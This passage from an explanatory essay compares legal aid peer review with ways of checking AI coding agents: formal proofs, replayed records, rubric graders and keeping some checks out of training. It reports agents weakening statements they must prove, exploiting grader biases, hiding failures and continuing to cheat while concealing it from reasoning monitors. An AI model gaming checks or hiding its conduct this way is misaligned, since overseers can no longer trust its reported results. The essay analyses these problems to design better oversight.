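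Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. Their company sells verification services, but they also cite research by others. In one study, the computer accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% of the statements had the intended meaning.

Anthropic reduced this risk by starting from existing tests and by proving properties of the compiled program rather than of a description of it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company never caught Claude taking shortcuts. When a mistake in the definitions made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version anyway. But Succinct found most of the project's problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

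Ordinary testing can help check a statement. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote a program that runs part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. Its results matched those of the standard version on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known special cases.

Legal aid has no equivalent of such a proof, because no number of interviews can prove that there isn't another witness.

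### Replaying and repeating the work

Unlike a lawyer's file, the record of an agent's work can include every command it ran and all the output. A reviewer can see whether the agent ran a check, though not always whether it considered the result.

The developer can also restore a saved copy of the task and run the check that the agent skipped. The Scottish researchers would have needed something like this to find out whether the missing witness interviews mattered. Suppose the developer does this for 300 records chosen at random from those in which the agent skipped the same check. If the check finds no defects, it would probably matter in less than 1% of such cases, and the agent may be right to skip it. If it finds defects in 15 of them, users are getting a defect that the check would have caught in about 5% of such cases.

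This works well for code, which a developer can usually restore exactly, but less well for a phone call with a customer or a purchase on a live website, where the customer or the site may respond differently the second time.

A developer can run two versions of an agent hundreds of times each on the same task, which also reduces the small-sample problem that stopped the Legal Aid Board from judging firms by results. It would take about 200 runs of each version to distinguish one that performs a check 90% of the time from one that performs it 80% of the time.

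Running one task 200 times reveals little about how an agent does on other tasks, so it is usually better to spread the runs over many tasks. Repetition also can't correct a biased grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some known biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that include assurances of their own quality. If a grader gives an agent credit for saying that it checked its work, 200 runs will produce a precise but misleading score.

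### Which checks to keep out of training

Training a model on a grader's scores can raise those scores without improving the model's work. In one of Yang and colleagues' medical experiments, the training grader's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one rose while the other fell. A developer who saw only the training grader's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

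Developers could train with the stronger judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. But training requires a grade for every attempt, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the weaker one. Developers would also need a new way to measure progress, which should be kept out of training and assess the work differently. An even stronger grader with the same criteria might not be enough, because judges without criteria were the ones that found the answers had become worse overall.

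*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) separates the reward from the audit to study cheating. A checker with known loopholes determines the reward, and a strict checker audits the results without affecting it. The same design would suit a study of skipped work, with ordinary tests determining the reward and reviewers counting the missing checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no grader. They had the model write answers with the criteria provided, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. In all four main experiments, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, as long as it isn't part of the reward.

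Selecting for a high test score can make the score misleading, even if it is never used as a reward. In SpecBench, the coding agent Codex had its largest gap between visible and secret test scores under a procedure that kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. This doesn't always happen, as another agent, OpenCode, had its largest gap under a different procedure. A developer who tries fifty versions of an agent and releases the one with the best secret score has partly selected for luck and for quirks of those tests, so secret tests need replacing from time to time.

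Whether a check belongs in training depends largely on whether an honest agent can pass it more easily than a dishonest one. On the present evidence, a sensible division would be:

| Check | Use in training? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of earlier features | Yes | The agent has to keep the old features working |
| Proofs of a statement the agent can't change | Yes | The checker accepts no gaps |
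| Criteria marked by a model | Yes, with a strong grader and varied criteria | Agents exploit a weak grader's mistakes |
| Confessions | Yes, with a separate reward | Agents will hide failures if admitting them is costly |
| Monitoring of the agent's reasoning | No | Agents can learn to conceal what they are doing |
| Replays and in-depth reviews of random records | No | They are expensive, and the developer needs an independent measure |

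The row on reasoning is based on the experiment by Baker and colleagues described earlier, in which a model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. The row on confessions is based mainly on OpenAI's small-scale tests, so it could change if larger tests go badly.

If a check is kept out of training, an agent gains nothing by passing it, because the result never affects its reward. Legal aid payers must also choose whether a check should have consequences for those being checked. In the English trial, the Board promised that results would not affect future contracts, which made firms less likely to try to impress the researchers. In routine peer review, a firm can lose its contract, which gives it a reason to do better work but also to write its files with the reviewer in mind.

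A developer can also change the training tasks instead of penalising the agent for what the reviewers found. If an agent rarely reads related files, for example, the developer can build new tasks whose tests fail unless it does. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar response to the copied repairs, which changed the training examples and the environments in which agents worked. The developer should then measure the result on fresh tasks, because the agent may have learned to read related files only in tasks that resemble the new ones.
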